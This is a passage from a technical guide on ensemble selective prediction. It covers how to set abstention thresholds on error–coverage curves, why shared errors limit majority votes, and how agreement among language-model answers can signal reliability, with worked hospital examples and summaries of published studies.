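Averaging the attributions over each ensemble's members made them more alike between ensembles, and steadily more so as the ensembles grew. On German credit, abstaining helped further by leaving out the unstable cases. But the attributions still differed between ensembles whose predictions never contradicted each other. A bank could train two such ensembles, refuse the same applicant with both, and give a different main reason each time. If the bank has to explain its refusals, it should compare the ensembles'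 explanations as well as their predictions.

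## Setting the threshold between coverage and error

Setting the threshold requires labels, unlike comparing ensembles, because the builder has to know how often the accepted predictions are right. A more lenient threshold raises coverage but usually raises the selective error too, so the builder has to decide how many more errors to tolerate for the added coverage.

### The error–coverage curve

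An error–coverage curve shows the selective error at every coverage the ensemble can reach. To draw one:

1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training or tuning the members.
2. Run the ensemble on each case and record its majority answer, whether that answer is right, and a score for agreement, such as the vote share.
3. Sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Start with the strictest threshold and lower it one step at a time. At each step, note the share of cases accepted and the error rate among them.

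The hospital's ensemble has only three possible thresholds, because its five members' votes on a tumour can split 5 to 0, 4 to 1 or 3 to 2. They were unanimous on 800 of the 1,000 scans and wrong on 40 of those. The table adds invented results for the other 200.

| Votes required | Scans accepted | Errors | Coverage | Selective error | Error rate among the scans just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
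| 5 | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 920 | 85 | 92% | 9.2% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12% | 43.8% |

The last column matters most for the decision. Suppose the hospital considers an error ten times as bad as an abstention, which by Hellman and Raviv's rule limits the chance of an error to 10%. Requiring only four votes adds 120 scans, and the ensemble is wrong on 37.5% of them. The selective error is still only 9.2% because it includes the 800 unanimous scans, which the hospital would have accepted anyway. Accepting the 120 makes sense only if an error is less than about 2.7 times as bad as an abstention.

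The same figure can be worked out from any two points on a published curve. If coverage rises from c₁ to c₂ and the selective error goes from e₁ to e₂, the error rate among the added cases is

(c₂e₂ − c₁e₁) / (c₂ − c₁).

With so few possible votes, many coverage levels can be reached only by splitting scans that have the same vote. To get 85% coverage, the hospital would have to accept 50 of the 120 scans with a 4 to 1 vote and reject the other 70. In *CHASE*, Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026) break such ties by a case's position in the dataset, which is harmless for finely graded scores because they rarely tie. Here, it would mean choosing which of the 120 scans to accept by their place in a file, and the ensemble was meant to remove that kind of arbitrariness.

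### What the curve has to beat

Abstaining at random is the weakest baseline. If the hospital drops 200 scans at random, the majority vote is still wrong on about 12% of the rest, so the curve of error against coverage is flat. This baseline should be drawn at the majority vote's 12% error rather than the single model's 13%, because the hospital gets that one-point improvement even if it never abstains.

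Abstaining on low average confidence is a much stronger competitor to abstaining on disagreement. Most models output a probability, so an ensemble can average these and abstain when the average is too close to 50%. Suppose all five members put the chance of a tumour at 55%. The vote is unanimous, but the average is only 55%. For another scan, four members give 95% and the fifth gives 30%, so the vote is 4 to 1 but the average is 82%. The unanimity rule accepts the first scan and abstains on the second, while a confidence threshold of 75% does the opposite. Finding out which rule makes fewer errors requires labelled cases.

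The two rules are the same for some models. A decision tree grown until every leaf contains a single class outputs either 0 or 1, so the average output of many such trees is their vote share.

Two abstention rules should be compared at the same coverage, and the comparison usually depends on fewer cases than it seems to. If each rule accepts 800 scans and 740 of those are common to both, only the 60 scans that each accepts alone can make their selective errors differ. If one group of 60 contains 12 errors and the other contains 18, the selective errors differ by 0.75 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

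Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it, which is the average selective error over all levels of coverage. For the hospital, abstaining at random gives an area of 0.12. A perfect score, which ranks every error below every right answer, gives

e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e) = 0.0075,

where e is the 12% error at full coverage. The area is convenient for ranking methods, but it gives as much weight to 10% coverage, which no hospital would accept, as to 90%.

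### The same threshold for different models

Cooper and colleagues fixed κ, the minimum self-consistency, at 0.75 in all their experiments, so each result is a single point on the curve of error against coverage. The table shows these points for three kinds of model. In simple ensembling the 101 members are single models, and in super ensembling each member is a vote of 51 models.

| Data and model | Error, single models | Simple: coverage | Simple: selective error | Super: coverage | Super: selective error |
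|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, logistic regression | 15% | 96% | 14% | 99% | 15% |
| Census income, random forests | 17% | 77% | 8% | 96% | 14% |
| Census income, decision trees | 19% | 69% | 7% | 94% | 14% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 33% | 77% | 28–29% | 96% | 31–32% |
| COMPAS, random forests | 36–37% | 46% | 23–24% | 89% | 30–32% |
| COMPAS, decision trees | 38–39% | 37% | 22–24% | 87% | 32–33% |

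The appendix gives abstention rates only by group, so the census totals are approximate. They assume that men make up two thirds of the records, as the group error rates imply. The COMPAS ranges cover its two racial groups. The abstention rate with random forests on COMPAS was almost half according to the main text, but about 54% according to the appendix.

The same κ led to very different coverage for different model types. On the census data, simple ensembling accepted nearly everyone when the members were logistic regressions, but only about two thirds when they were decision trees. A threshold that suits one pipeline is therefore a poor guide to the right one for another, and a builder who switches model type has to redraw the curve.

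The error rate was about 40% on the census cases where the random forests abstained. If that figure refers to the majority's answers, a plain majority vote on every case would have been wrong 15% to 16% of the time. Voting would then account for only one or two percentage points of the fall in error from 17% to 8%, and abstaining for the rest.

Super ensembling increased coverage but lost most of that improvement. Per 100 people, simple ensembling made about 77 predictions, with 6 wrong, and super ensembling made about 96, with 13 wrong. The 18 or 19 additional predictions added about 7 errors, an error rate of more than a third. That is only slightly better than predicting for the same number of people chosen at random from those on whom simple ensembling had abstained. A simple ensemble with a lower κ might have done as well, but Cooper and colleagues don't report one.

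On the census data in the table, 101 logistic regressions reached about 96% coverage with 14% error, and so did a super ensemble of 5,151 random forests. At that coverage, the forests' extra computation brought almost no benefit. The forests are more useful to someone who can accept 77% coverage, where their error is well below what logistic regression reaches at this κ.

A low selective error can also hide an ensemble that predicts the same answer almost every time. On German credit records, simple ensembling with decision trees cut the error from about 32% to just under 10%, while abstaining on 65% of people. But about 98% of the predictions it made were "good credit", and nearly all the remaining errors were bad risks that it labeled good. Plotting error against coverage separately for each predicted answer would reveal this.

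### Capping the number of reviews

Many organisations start from the number of cases their staff can review. Banerjee and colleagues set their threshold this way, using a score that has two parts:

score = |average probability − ½| − average change in a member's probability when the input changes slightly.

The first part is the ensemble's margin, its distance from an even split. The second is a penalty for predictions that a tiny change would move. If ten members give an average probability of 0.90, the margin is 0.40. If small changes to the input move their outputs by 0.03 on average, the score is 0.37. The ensemble predicts when the score is at least β, the threshold, and sends the case to an expert otherwise. (One definition in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the algorithm and the results agree on the direction given here.)

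For text, the changes apply to the embedding, the list of numbers into which a language model converts its input. For each case, the program draws random points from a library of 200, all at a small fixed distance from the original embedding, and runs every ensemble member on them. Computing the score therefore takes many more predictions per case than computing the margin alone.

Banerjee and colleagues chose β with the full pool of 100 fine-tuned models, each with an error rate within three percentage points of the best one found. The procedure has three steps:

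1. Measure the pool's error rate and add 15 percentage points. This is the largest share of cases that may go to review.
2. Raise β step by step from −0.5, which sends more and more cases to review.
3. Keep the highest β at which the share reviewed stays within the limit.

With an error rate of 14%, the limit is 29% of cases sent for review. A perfect score would then catch every error and still leave room for 15 unnecessary reviews per 100 cases. The smaller ensembles used a β that was 0.01 lower.

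The next table gives the share of cases reviewed and the share of wrong predictions that were not reviewed, both calculated from the paper's detailed outcome counts. BERT, RoBERTa and T0 are language models. For the last two tasks, the researchers turned each row of a data table into text.

| Task and model | One model: reviewed, escaped | Ten models: reviewed, escaped | Pool of 100: reviewed, escaped |
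|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases (MRPC), BERT | 21%, 45% | 31%, 21% | 38%, 12% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC), RoBERTa | 16%, 50% | 22%, 33% | 26%, 30% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 15%, 39% | 19%, 29% | 24%, 19% |
| Bank marketing, T0 | 24%, 51% | 26%, 44% | 36%, 29% |
| Census income, T0 | 25%, 47% | 28%, 39% | 35%, 29% |

All of these beat random review, which would miss 69% of errors if it covered 31% of cases. But the first row, the paper's main example, is the most favourable. On the bank data, ten models still missed 44% of the errors.

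The paper's text gives slightly different rounded rates for that main example and places most of the gain between three and ten members. In the counts, however, the largest fall comes earlier, from 45% with one model to 26% with three, followed by a smaller fall to 21% with ten. Some of the first fall came from reviewing more, because the share reviewed rose from 21% to about 30%. That share rose by only one more point between three and ten members, so the fall from 26% to 21% is better evidence that extra members help.

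When the ensemble grew from 30 members to the full pool of 100, reviews rose from 31% to 38% and escapes fell from 19% to 12%. The likely cause is the 0.01 difference in the threshold β, since an average over 30 models should already be close to the average over 100. Fine-tuned language models are often extremely confident, so many scores bunch just below the maximum of 0.5, and a tiny shift in β can change the outcome for many cases. A builder should count the cases just above and just below a threshold before adopting it.

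The pool also exceeded its limit on reviews in all five settings, by nine percentage points in the main example and by two or three in the others. The paper doesn't explain why. A hospital with a fixed number of radiologists would have to measure the actual number of reviews on new cases.

### Does disagreement add anything to average confidence?

Banerjee and colleagues' margin is average confidence in another form, so their results are an indirect test. They measured how closely several scores, computed from a few models, matched the ranking of cases by disagreement in the whole pool. With ten models, the full score had rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.89 across six combinations of task and model (1 would be a perfect match). The margin alone was never more than 0.01 lower, and on the census data it was slightly higher. With five models, the penalty raised the correlation more in one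 case, from 0.85 to 0.89 on paraphrases with BERT.

So average confidence already contains most of the information this score gives about disagreement. That makes a large gain from counting votes less likely but still possible, because the correlations measure agreement with the pool, not with the truth. Cooper and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of voting and saw no major differences in their results, though they give no figures for the comparison.

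The strongest claim for combining the two signals comes from medical imaging. Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, in *DEGRE*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, train a small network to decide when an ensemble should abstain. It works as follows:

1. Train three or five image classifiers and average their probabilities.
2. For each image in a labelled validation set, compute the average confidence in the top answer and a second number meant to capture disagreement. Record whether the ensemble was wrong.
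3. Train the small network, called a gate, to predict from these two numbers whether the ensemble is wrong.
4. For a new image, abstain if the predicted chance of an error exceeds a threshold. The threshold balances a target accuracy, here 99%, against a target abstention rate of 5% and a measure of how well calibrated the system is.

Across twelve collections of scans and X-rays, the area under the error–coverage curve was 68% smaller on average than for a standard ensemble that abstains on low confidence.

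The second number is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures how evenly the average is spread over the possible answers, not how much the members disagree. Suppose five members all give a tumour a probability of 0.7 on one scan, but give 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 on another. The members disagree only on the second scan, but both averages are 0.7, so the entropy is the same. With two possible answers, entropy depends only on average confidence and adds no information to it. With more answers, entropy also reflects the probabilities of the runners-up, but still not the spread between members.

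Disagreement can't be what improved the results on yes-or-no questions. The gate is trained on labelled mistakes, so it might, for example, have learned that the ensemble is often wrong within a certain range of fairly high confidence. Nguyen Hong and colleagues also combined the two numbers with a fixed formula instead of a gate. The area then fell from 0.0334 to 0.0282 on a set of head CT scans but rose from 0.0058 to 0.0081 on a set of COVID-19 scans.

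The size of the improvement is uncertain too. The paper gives full results for six of the twelve collections, and for five-member ensembles, two collections of brain-haemorrhage scans account for over 90% of the total reduction in area. The rates reported for one of them are consistent with a test set of 30 images. At the chosen thresholds, the standard ensemble abstained on five of these and made two errors on the other 25, while the gated one abstained on two and made two errors on the other 28, a difference of three images.

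The other collection seems to have 324 test images. The standard ensemble abstained on 15 of them and made 16 errors on the rest, while the gated ensemble abstained on 24 and made about 14 errors. Nine more abstentions therefore prevented about two errors, a small improvement given that the gated ensemble's area under the curve on the same images was a fifth as large (0.0043 against 0.0221). Builders should therefore look at the part of the curve that their system will use.

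Two scores can also have nearly the same selective error but lead to abstentions on different cases. Jhawar and colleagues classify simulated videos of two vesicles, tiny bubbles enclosed by a membrane, as connected or separate. Their method compares how well each explanation predicts the next frame. At 80% coverage, its selective error was 3.80%, compared with 3.82% for a conventional ensemble, but four percentage points more of its abstentions were on videos that the simulator had marked as truly ambiguous.

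None of these studies directly compares the errors from voting and average confidence using the same members at the same coverage. Until someone does so for the task at hand, average confidence is the sensible default for choosing which predictions to withhold. Votes are still needed for the guarantees about the mode prediction.

### Choosing, freezing and rechecking a threshold

A builder can proceed as follows:

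1. Split the labelled cases into a tuning set and a test set before looking at any results.
2. Build the ensemble at the size that will go into use.
3. Run it on the tuning set and draw curves for the vote, for average confidence and for random abstention.
4. Choose a threshold by one stated criterion: review capacity, a limit on the selective error, or the relative cost of errors and abstentions.
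5. Freeze the members, the abstention rule and the threshold.
6. Run the frozen system once on the test set. Report coverage, selective error and the error rate among the accepted cases closest to the threshold.
7. Repeat the whole procedure after any retraining.

A threshold chosen to fit review capacity can be set without labels. Jhawar and colleagues choose a target coverage and set the threshold at the matching quantile of their validation scores. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the score below which 20% of the validation cases fall.

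A limit on error is harder to apply because the measured error depends partly on chance. Suppose the limit is 5%, but the true selective error at some threshold is 6%. In a sample with 300 accepted cases, the measured error will still be 5% or less more than a quarter of the time. If a builder tries many thresholds on the test set and keeps the most lenient one that passes, each threshold is another chance to pass by luck, and the error rate reported for the chosen one will tend to be too low. The same test set can't reveal this problem because it was used to choose the threshold.

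When labels are too scarce to split, the builder can test thresholds in a fixed order instead. The builder lists them from strictest to most lenient and tests in turn whether each one's true selective error is below 5%. A bad threshold, one whose true error is 5% or more, must have at most a 5% chance of passing its test. With 300 accepted cases, that allows at most eight errors. The builder stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. This procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time however long the list is. The list should start at a threshold that accepts at least 59 cases, since with fewer, even zero errors would not be enough evidence to pass.

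The published studies vary in how well they separate the data used to choose the threshold from the data used to test it. Cooper and colleagues used one κ throughout, so their error rates weren't lowered by a search over thresholds. Banerjee and colleagues report setting β on a held-out test set and describe no further data for the final evaluation. This probably biased their results only slightly, since they chose β by the number of reviews and not by the errors that escaped review. Nguyen Hong and colleagues don't say which images they used to choose their threshold. If they used the images that trained the gate, its scores would look more reliable than they are.

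Jhawar and colleagues developed their system on simulated videos, then applied it to 11 real pairs of vesicles without retraining it or changing the threshold. It accepted eight pairs and made no errors on them. With only eight cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence, so a threshold fixed in advance also has to be tested on enough cases.

Coverage is the easiest metric to monitor after deployment. If an ensemble accepted 80% of the test cases, it should accept between about 77% and 83% of the next 1,000. A figure outside that range suggests that the incoming cases or something in the pipeline has changed.

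However, the error on accepted cases can rise while coverage holds steady, and the builder can't detect this from the labels people give to abstained cases. The builder therefore also needs labels for a random sample of accepted cases. At a selective error of 5%, a sample of 200 will contain about ten mistakes. If the builder redraws the curve whenever a sample contains 17 or more, they will do so unnecessarily in about one check in 40, and will catch a rise to 10% about four times in five.

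## Checking for errors that all members share

Agreement is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that the members fail on different cases. In the invented hospital example, a single model is wrong on 13% of scans. If five such models erred independently, all five would be wrong on the same scan about once in 27,000 scans (0.13⁵). In the example, all five were wrong on 40 of 1,000 scans. Language models also make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

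### How correlated errors limit a vote

Give each member a score of 1 on a scan if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over many scans, the score has variance σ² = e(1 − e), where e is the member's error rate. Let ρ be the correlation between two members' scores. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same scans. The share of n members that are right then has variance

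ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

The variance of the members' average prediction is the sum of their n variances (σ² each) and n(n − 1) covariances (ρσ² each), divided by n². *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) uses the same sum to bound the error of a majority vote.

Only the second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. If each member is wrong on 10% of scans, σ² is 0.09, and the variance is as follows.

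| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.045 | 0.081 |

At ρ = 0.5, a hundred members are worth about two independent ones. At ρ = 0.9, they are worth 1.1.

The earlier calculations treated members as independent runs of the pipeline, and for any single scan they still are. The correlation appears across scans, because some scans are harder than others for every run. The floor ρσ² is the variance of the pipeline's success rate across scans, and adding runs can't change it.

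### When disagreement equals error

Labeling data is expensive, so it would be useful to estimate the error rate from disagreement alone. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that pairs of image networks disagreed about as often as each one was wrong. They proved that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated. Calibrated here means that vote shares match the true frequencies. For example, among cases where 80% of runs answer "yes", the right answer is "yes" 80% of the time.

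For a yes-or-no question the proof is short. Take all the cases where a share q of runs answer "yes".

1. Two runs disagree if one answers "yes" and the other "no", which happens with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
2. By calibration, a share q of these cases are truly "yes", and a run gets each of them wrong with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q are truly "no", and a run gets each of them wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore also 2q(1 − q).
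3. The rates are equal for every q, so they are equal over all cases.

At q = 0.8, for example, both are 32%. In a calibrated ensemble, the truth behaves like one more run of the pipeline.

This condition assumes that the errors that matter most here, those that all members share, do not occur. If every run answers "yes", q is 1, and calibration then requires all those answers to be right. A close match between disagreement and error does not show that the condition holds. The table compares two invented pipelines.

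| | Some scans fool every run | Some scans split the runs |
|---|---|---|
| How errors arise | Every run is wrong on 5.3% of scans and has a 5% chance of error on each of the others | Every run guesses at random on 20% of scans and is right on the others |
| Error rate of one model | 10% | 10% |
| Disagreement between two models | 9% | 10% |
| Correlation ρ | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Scans on which five members are all wrong | 5.3% | 0.6% |
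| Scans on which a very large ensemble is unanimously wrong | 5.3% | 0% |

The disagreement rate is close to the error rate in both columns, and the correlations are also similar. But in the pipeline where every run gets some of the same scans wrong, more than half of each model's errors would stay hidden however many runs were added. Telling the two pipelines apart requires counting the unanimous wrong answers on labelled cases.

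Real networks don't satisfy the equality case by case either. Jiang and colleagues note that disagreement exceeds error on a significant fraction of cases and falls below it on another, and that the differences roughly cancel. The match also depends on how the networks are made to differ. With 10,000 training photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories, networks trained on separate data disagreed on 35.4% of test images and were wrong on 34.1%. Networks that shared their data and differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 30.7% and were wrong on 33.7%. Disagreement is thus more likely to understate error in an ensemble that varies only the starting weights.

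Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theorem is nearly a restatement of calibration. The disagreement rate is the error rate that the vote shares imply, so it matches the actual error rate when the vote shares are accurate. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and with labels one can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

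Kirsch and Gal also tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken photographs from another source in the same ten categories. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. So disagreement can help rank cases by risk, but it is a poor estimate of how many answers are wrong.

### When the data change

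Jiang and colleagues tried their method on pictures in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks already trained on a large photograph collection, disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations. It did not match when they trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or when they trained on sketches and tested on photographs. A builder without labels would not have known which combinations to trust.

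A later paper, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), plots how often many pairs of networks agree on old data against how often they agree on new data. When those points fall on a straight line, the networks' accuracies tend to fall on nearly the same line, so a builder can fit it without labeling the new data and use it to estimate their accuracy there. The pattern held across many networks and datasets, but it isn't universal.

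*ODD* (2025) builds on a more adversarial method by Rosenfeld and Garg. A model's error on the new data equals its error on the old data plus the increase in its disagreement with the true labels. Measuring that increase requires labels for the new data, so the builder instead trains a critic, a second model that agrees with the first on the old data and contradicts it as often as possible on the new. If the model's disagreement with the critic increases at least as much as its disagreement with the true labels, adding the critic's increase to the old error gives an upper limit on the new error, after an allowance for sampling. This method at least searches for hidden errors instead of relying on members to disagree. But *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that if training produces too weak a critic, the limit comes out low and the true error can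 exceed it.

These methods estimate an overall error rate but don't identify which accepted answers are wrong. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, examined the accepted answers. They trained five networks to recommend for or against a needle biopsy of a thyroid nodule. An image went to a radiologist if the members' probabilities differed too much or their average was in the middle range. They then applied the system unchanged to images from another collection.

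| | Original collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant nodules | 71.5% | 38.4% |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
| Biopsy recommendations where the nodule was malignant | 95% | 62% |
| Benign nodules recommended for biopsy | 10% | 22% |

Reviews doubled, so the rules did respond to the change, but the remaining biopsy recommendations were much less reliable. The different mix of nodules explains part of this. If the ensemble had treated benign and malignant nodules as before, about 83% of its recommendations would have been for malignant ones. The share fell further, to 62%, because the ensemble handled the new images differently, which may partly reflect a change in how they were cropped. The stricter threshold used in the study's main test sent 84% of images to a radiologist, but 22 of the 94 remaining biopsy recommendations were still for benign nodules.

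On the original collection, the average confidence of the same five members ranked errors better than their disagreement did. The area under the error–coverage curve was 0.031 for confidence and 0.045 for disagreement. One likely reason is that disagreement misses images for which all five members put the risk near 50%.

### Chest X-rays and larger networks

In the study by Lockfisch and colleagues, the chest X-ray models answered yes or no for each of five conditions. The 2.7% disagreement and 16.4% error mentioned earlier, both for one architecture, show how closely their mistakes coincide. On a yes-or-no question, the correlation between two models' errors is

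ρ = 1 − D / (2e(1 − e)),

where D is the disagreement rate and e the error rate. For these X-rays ρ is about 0.90, compared with 0.48 for the same architecture on breast ultrasounds. Two X-ray models gave the same wrong answer at least 15% of the time. An ensemble of two that predicts only when both agree would answer 97% of the questions and still get more than 15% of them wrong.

Lockfisch and colleagues attribute these errors to biases that the models share, but they don't trace the cause. The training labels may be one source. Some labels marked a condition as uncertain, and the researchers converted these to "yes" for three of the five conditions and to "no" for the other two. Every model learned from the same converted labels, so any mistakes the conversion introduced would show up in all 50 models, regardless of seed.

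A better model can remove some shared errors. Lockfisch and colleagues compared two versions of EfficientNet, one with 5.3 million parameters and one with 19.5 million, by training 50 models of each on every collection.

| Images | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in the share of cases on which all 50 models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points |
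| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points |
| Retinal scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points |

Stability rose clearly only where accuracy did. On the retinal scans and the abdominal CTs, there were also fewer errors that all members shared. With the larger network, the members agreed unanimously on slightly fewer CT cases. This is no loss if the newly disputed cases are former shared errors, since the ensemble can now abstain on them, but some were cases that all the smaller networks had got right.

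Larger networks can also agree more without being more accurate. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained networks of different widths on handwritten digits. The wider ones were about as accurate as the narrow ones but disagreed less, even on pictures of clothing, where no digit is the right answer. Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages over many internal parts and so already behaves like an ensemble. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles ("super ensembling"), in which differences within each member are averaged out before the members are compared.

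Disagreement fell on the digits as well as the clothing, and it separated the two slightly better as width increased. But because disagreement is lower overall, a threshold chosen for a small network may accept far too many inputs with a large one. A builder who switches to a larger network should also count the unanimous wrong answers before treating the extra agreement as an improvement.

### More varied members

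Training members to differ more, so that they share fewer errors, often helps ensembles of small networks but often harms ensembles of large ones. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of three or four networks, many with an extra term that rewarded or penalised disagreement during training. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and had no significant effect on 29%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the strongest reward lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

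Abe and colleagues attribute this to large networks being right and confident on most cases. The training term can't single out future errors, so it also pushes members apart on cases they would all have got right, where any difference does harm. They found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images with the most added disagreement. Their ensembles always made a prediction, so the study doesn't measure selective error. But an ensemble that abstains would presumably give up many of those right answers and lose coverage because of disagreement that carries little information.

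An ensemble can mix architectures without performing worse if its members are equally good. In over 1,000 ensembles that Abe and colleagues assembled from existing networks, mixed ensembles did slightly better than uniform ones whose members performed equally well. Using better members helped much more, even though they agreed with each other more.

Mixing different kinds of models also can't expose every shared error. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) reports that every network in its comparison, regardless of architecture or training method, misclassified the same 11.5% of ImageNet's test photographs, and that faulty labels don't account for these errors. An ensemble of all those networks would still have missed them if it looked only at whether its members were right or wrong. With 1,000 categories, the members may at least give different wrong answers, which is impossible on a yes-or-no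 question.

More recent results mostly concern how members come to differ. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examines an efficient method that derives all members from one set of weights by rescaling them. In a test on handwritten digits, four such members almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images, while separately trained networks disagreed substantially. Agreement among members derived this way is therefore very weak evidence that a prediction is correct.

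In a study of crop photographs, *ST-LoRA* (2026) gives each member differently altered training images. For fully trained networks, this made the ensemble's confidence much better calibrated on shifted data but reduced accuracy somewhat. That may be worthwhile for an ensemble that abstains, because abstention depends on well-calibrated confidence. Training members jointly is riskier. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) warns of "learner collusion", in which the members' measured diversity rises without improving predictions on new data. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), there is still no good theory of the link between diversity and calibration on shifted data.

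The better test is therefore to count the wrong answers that the old and new ensembles each accept on labelled cases at the same coverage. A diversity score is the wrong target because weak members disagree often simply by making more errors. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that common scores for language models do not separate this effect from diversity.

### Checks that use labels

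The most direct check is to label a random sample of the cases on which all members agree. The people labelling them shouldn't see the ensemble's answer first, since it may sway them. Where possible, the labels should also come from a different source than the training labels. If radiologists mislabelled a type of tumour in the training data, the same radiologists may well approve the ensemble's mistakes, whereas biopsy results would expose them.

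Suppose the hospital labels 300 unanimous scans and finds no errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. At r = 1% that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the hospital can rule out error rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. If the ensemble accepts 100,000 scans a year, as many as 1,000 of its answers could still be wrong. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 labelled scans without an error. If the sample contains errors, the Clopper–Pearson method, which Lockfisch and colleagues used to compare accuracies, gives the corresponding limit, which is 2.6% for three errors in 300 and 7.6% for 15.

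A random sample gives little information about small groups. If 2% of unanimous scans show a rare type of tumour, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if the ensemble gets all six right, its error rate for that type could be as high as 39%. Shared errors are likely to cluster in such groups, because a gap in the training data affects every member of the ensemble.

So the hospital also needs a test set of cases that it expects to be hard, such as rare tumours, poor images and scans from an unusual machine. People can be good at choosing them. In Meding's study, people predicted with 81.4% accuracy which photographs all the networks would get right and which all would get wrong, though radiologists may do better or worse on scans. The hospital can use the test set to find kinds of case where the members are confidently wrong together, and then send those kinds to a radiologist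 however the members vote. The error rate on a hand-picked set doesn't apply to ordinary cases. If the developers train the members on these cases, they need new ones for the next test.

The hospital has to repeat both checks when its data change, for instance after it buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. A small first sample is enough to catch a large deterioration. If 30 of the thyroid ensemble's biopsy recommendations from the new collection had been labelled, about 11 would have been for benign nodules, instead of the one or two expected from its original results.

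## Using agreement among language models

Training a large language model costs too much to repeat just to compare answers, so a builder has to assemble an ensemble from models that already exist. A member may be another answer from the same model, an answer to a reworded prompt, a fine-tuned copy of the model, or another company's model. These options differ greatly in which errors they expose. Because language models answer in free text, the builder also has to decide when two answers count as the same vote.

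### What can serve as a member

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from several likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature 0 the model takes the most likely continuation, while at higher temperatures the same prompt can produce different answers. Collecting several answers to the same prompt is called repeated sampling.

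| Member | Variation it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample from the same model | Chance in generating the text | Mistakes the model makes nearly every time |
| Reworded prompt | Dependence on wording or on the order of the options | Mistakes in what the model has learned |
| Fine-tuned copy, as in Banerjee and colleagues' pool | Seeds and data used in fine-tuning | Anything inherited from the original model |
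| Another company's model | One developer's choice of data and design | Mistakes common to most developers' models |

Repeated samples come closest to the independent runs that the vote test requires. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated unknown quantities, and a model's separate answers to the same question were practically uncorrelated once its average error on that question was subtracted. But the pipeline here is one model with one prompt, so the mode prediction is only that model's usual answer to that wording.

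A model's majority answer can depend heavily on the order of the answer options, and sampling repeatedly with one order does not reveal this. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of 48 graduate-level science questions and drew 50 samples for each ordering. The majority answer kept the same content under every ordering for 56% of the questions with GPT-4.1 and only 35% with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

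*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) compared three kinds of ensemble member, using eight open-weight models and 1,000 questions from each of six collections. Each model answered each question at temperature 0, and Chejarla checked that answer against one other answer. The coverage and error figures below are approximate because they are calculated from the averages for each collection.

| Source of the second answer | Share of wrong answers it repeats, by collection | Coverage if both must agree | Selective error |
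|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, temperature 0.8 | 41–77% | 84% | 13.5% |
| Same model, reworded prompt | 27–55% | 79% | 10.5% |
| Another company's model | 19–44% | 76% | 7.7% |

Without a second answer to check against, the error rate was about 24%. Checking with another sample accepted about eight more answers per 100 questions than checking with another company's model, but more than two thirds of those extra answers were wrong. Checking with a reworded prompt confirmed about as many right answers as checking with the other company's model, roughly 70 per 100 questions, but it let through eight wrong answers instead of six.

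Rewording the prompt doesn't always improve a majority vote. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), one model was given a different solving strategy for each attempt at competition mathematics problems. This was meant to make its errors less alike, but it didn't improve the majority vote. The experiment was designed to make the vote more accurate, not to improve abstention.

### Counting votes on free text

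If the answer is a number or the letter of an option, a program can strip out units and punctuation and look for exact matches. For other answers, it has to group them by meaning. A common procedure works as follows:

1. Collect n answers, and let the first one start a group.
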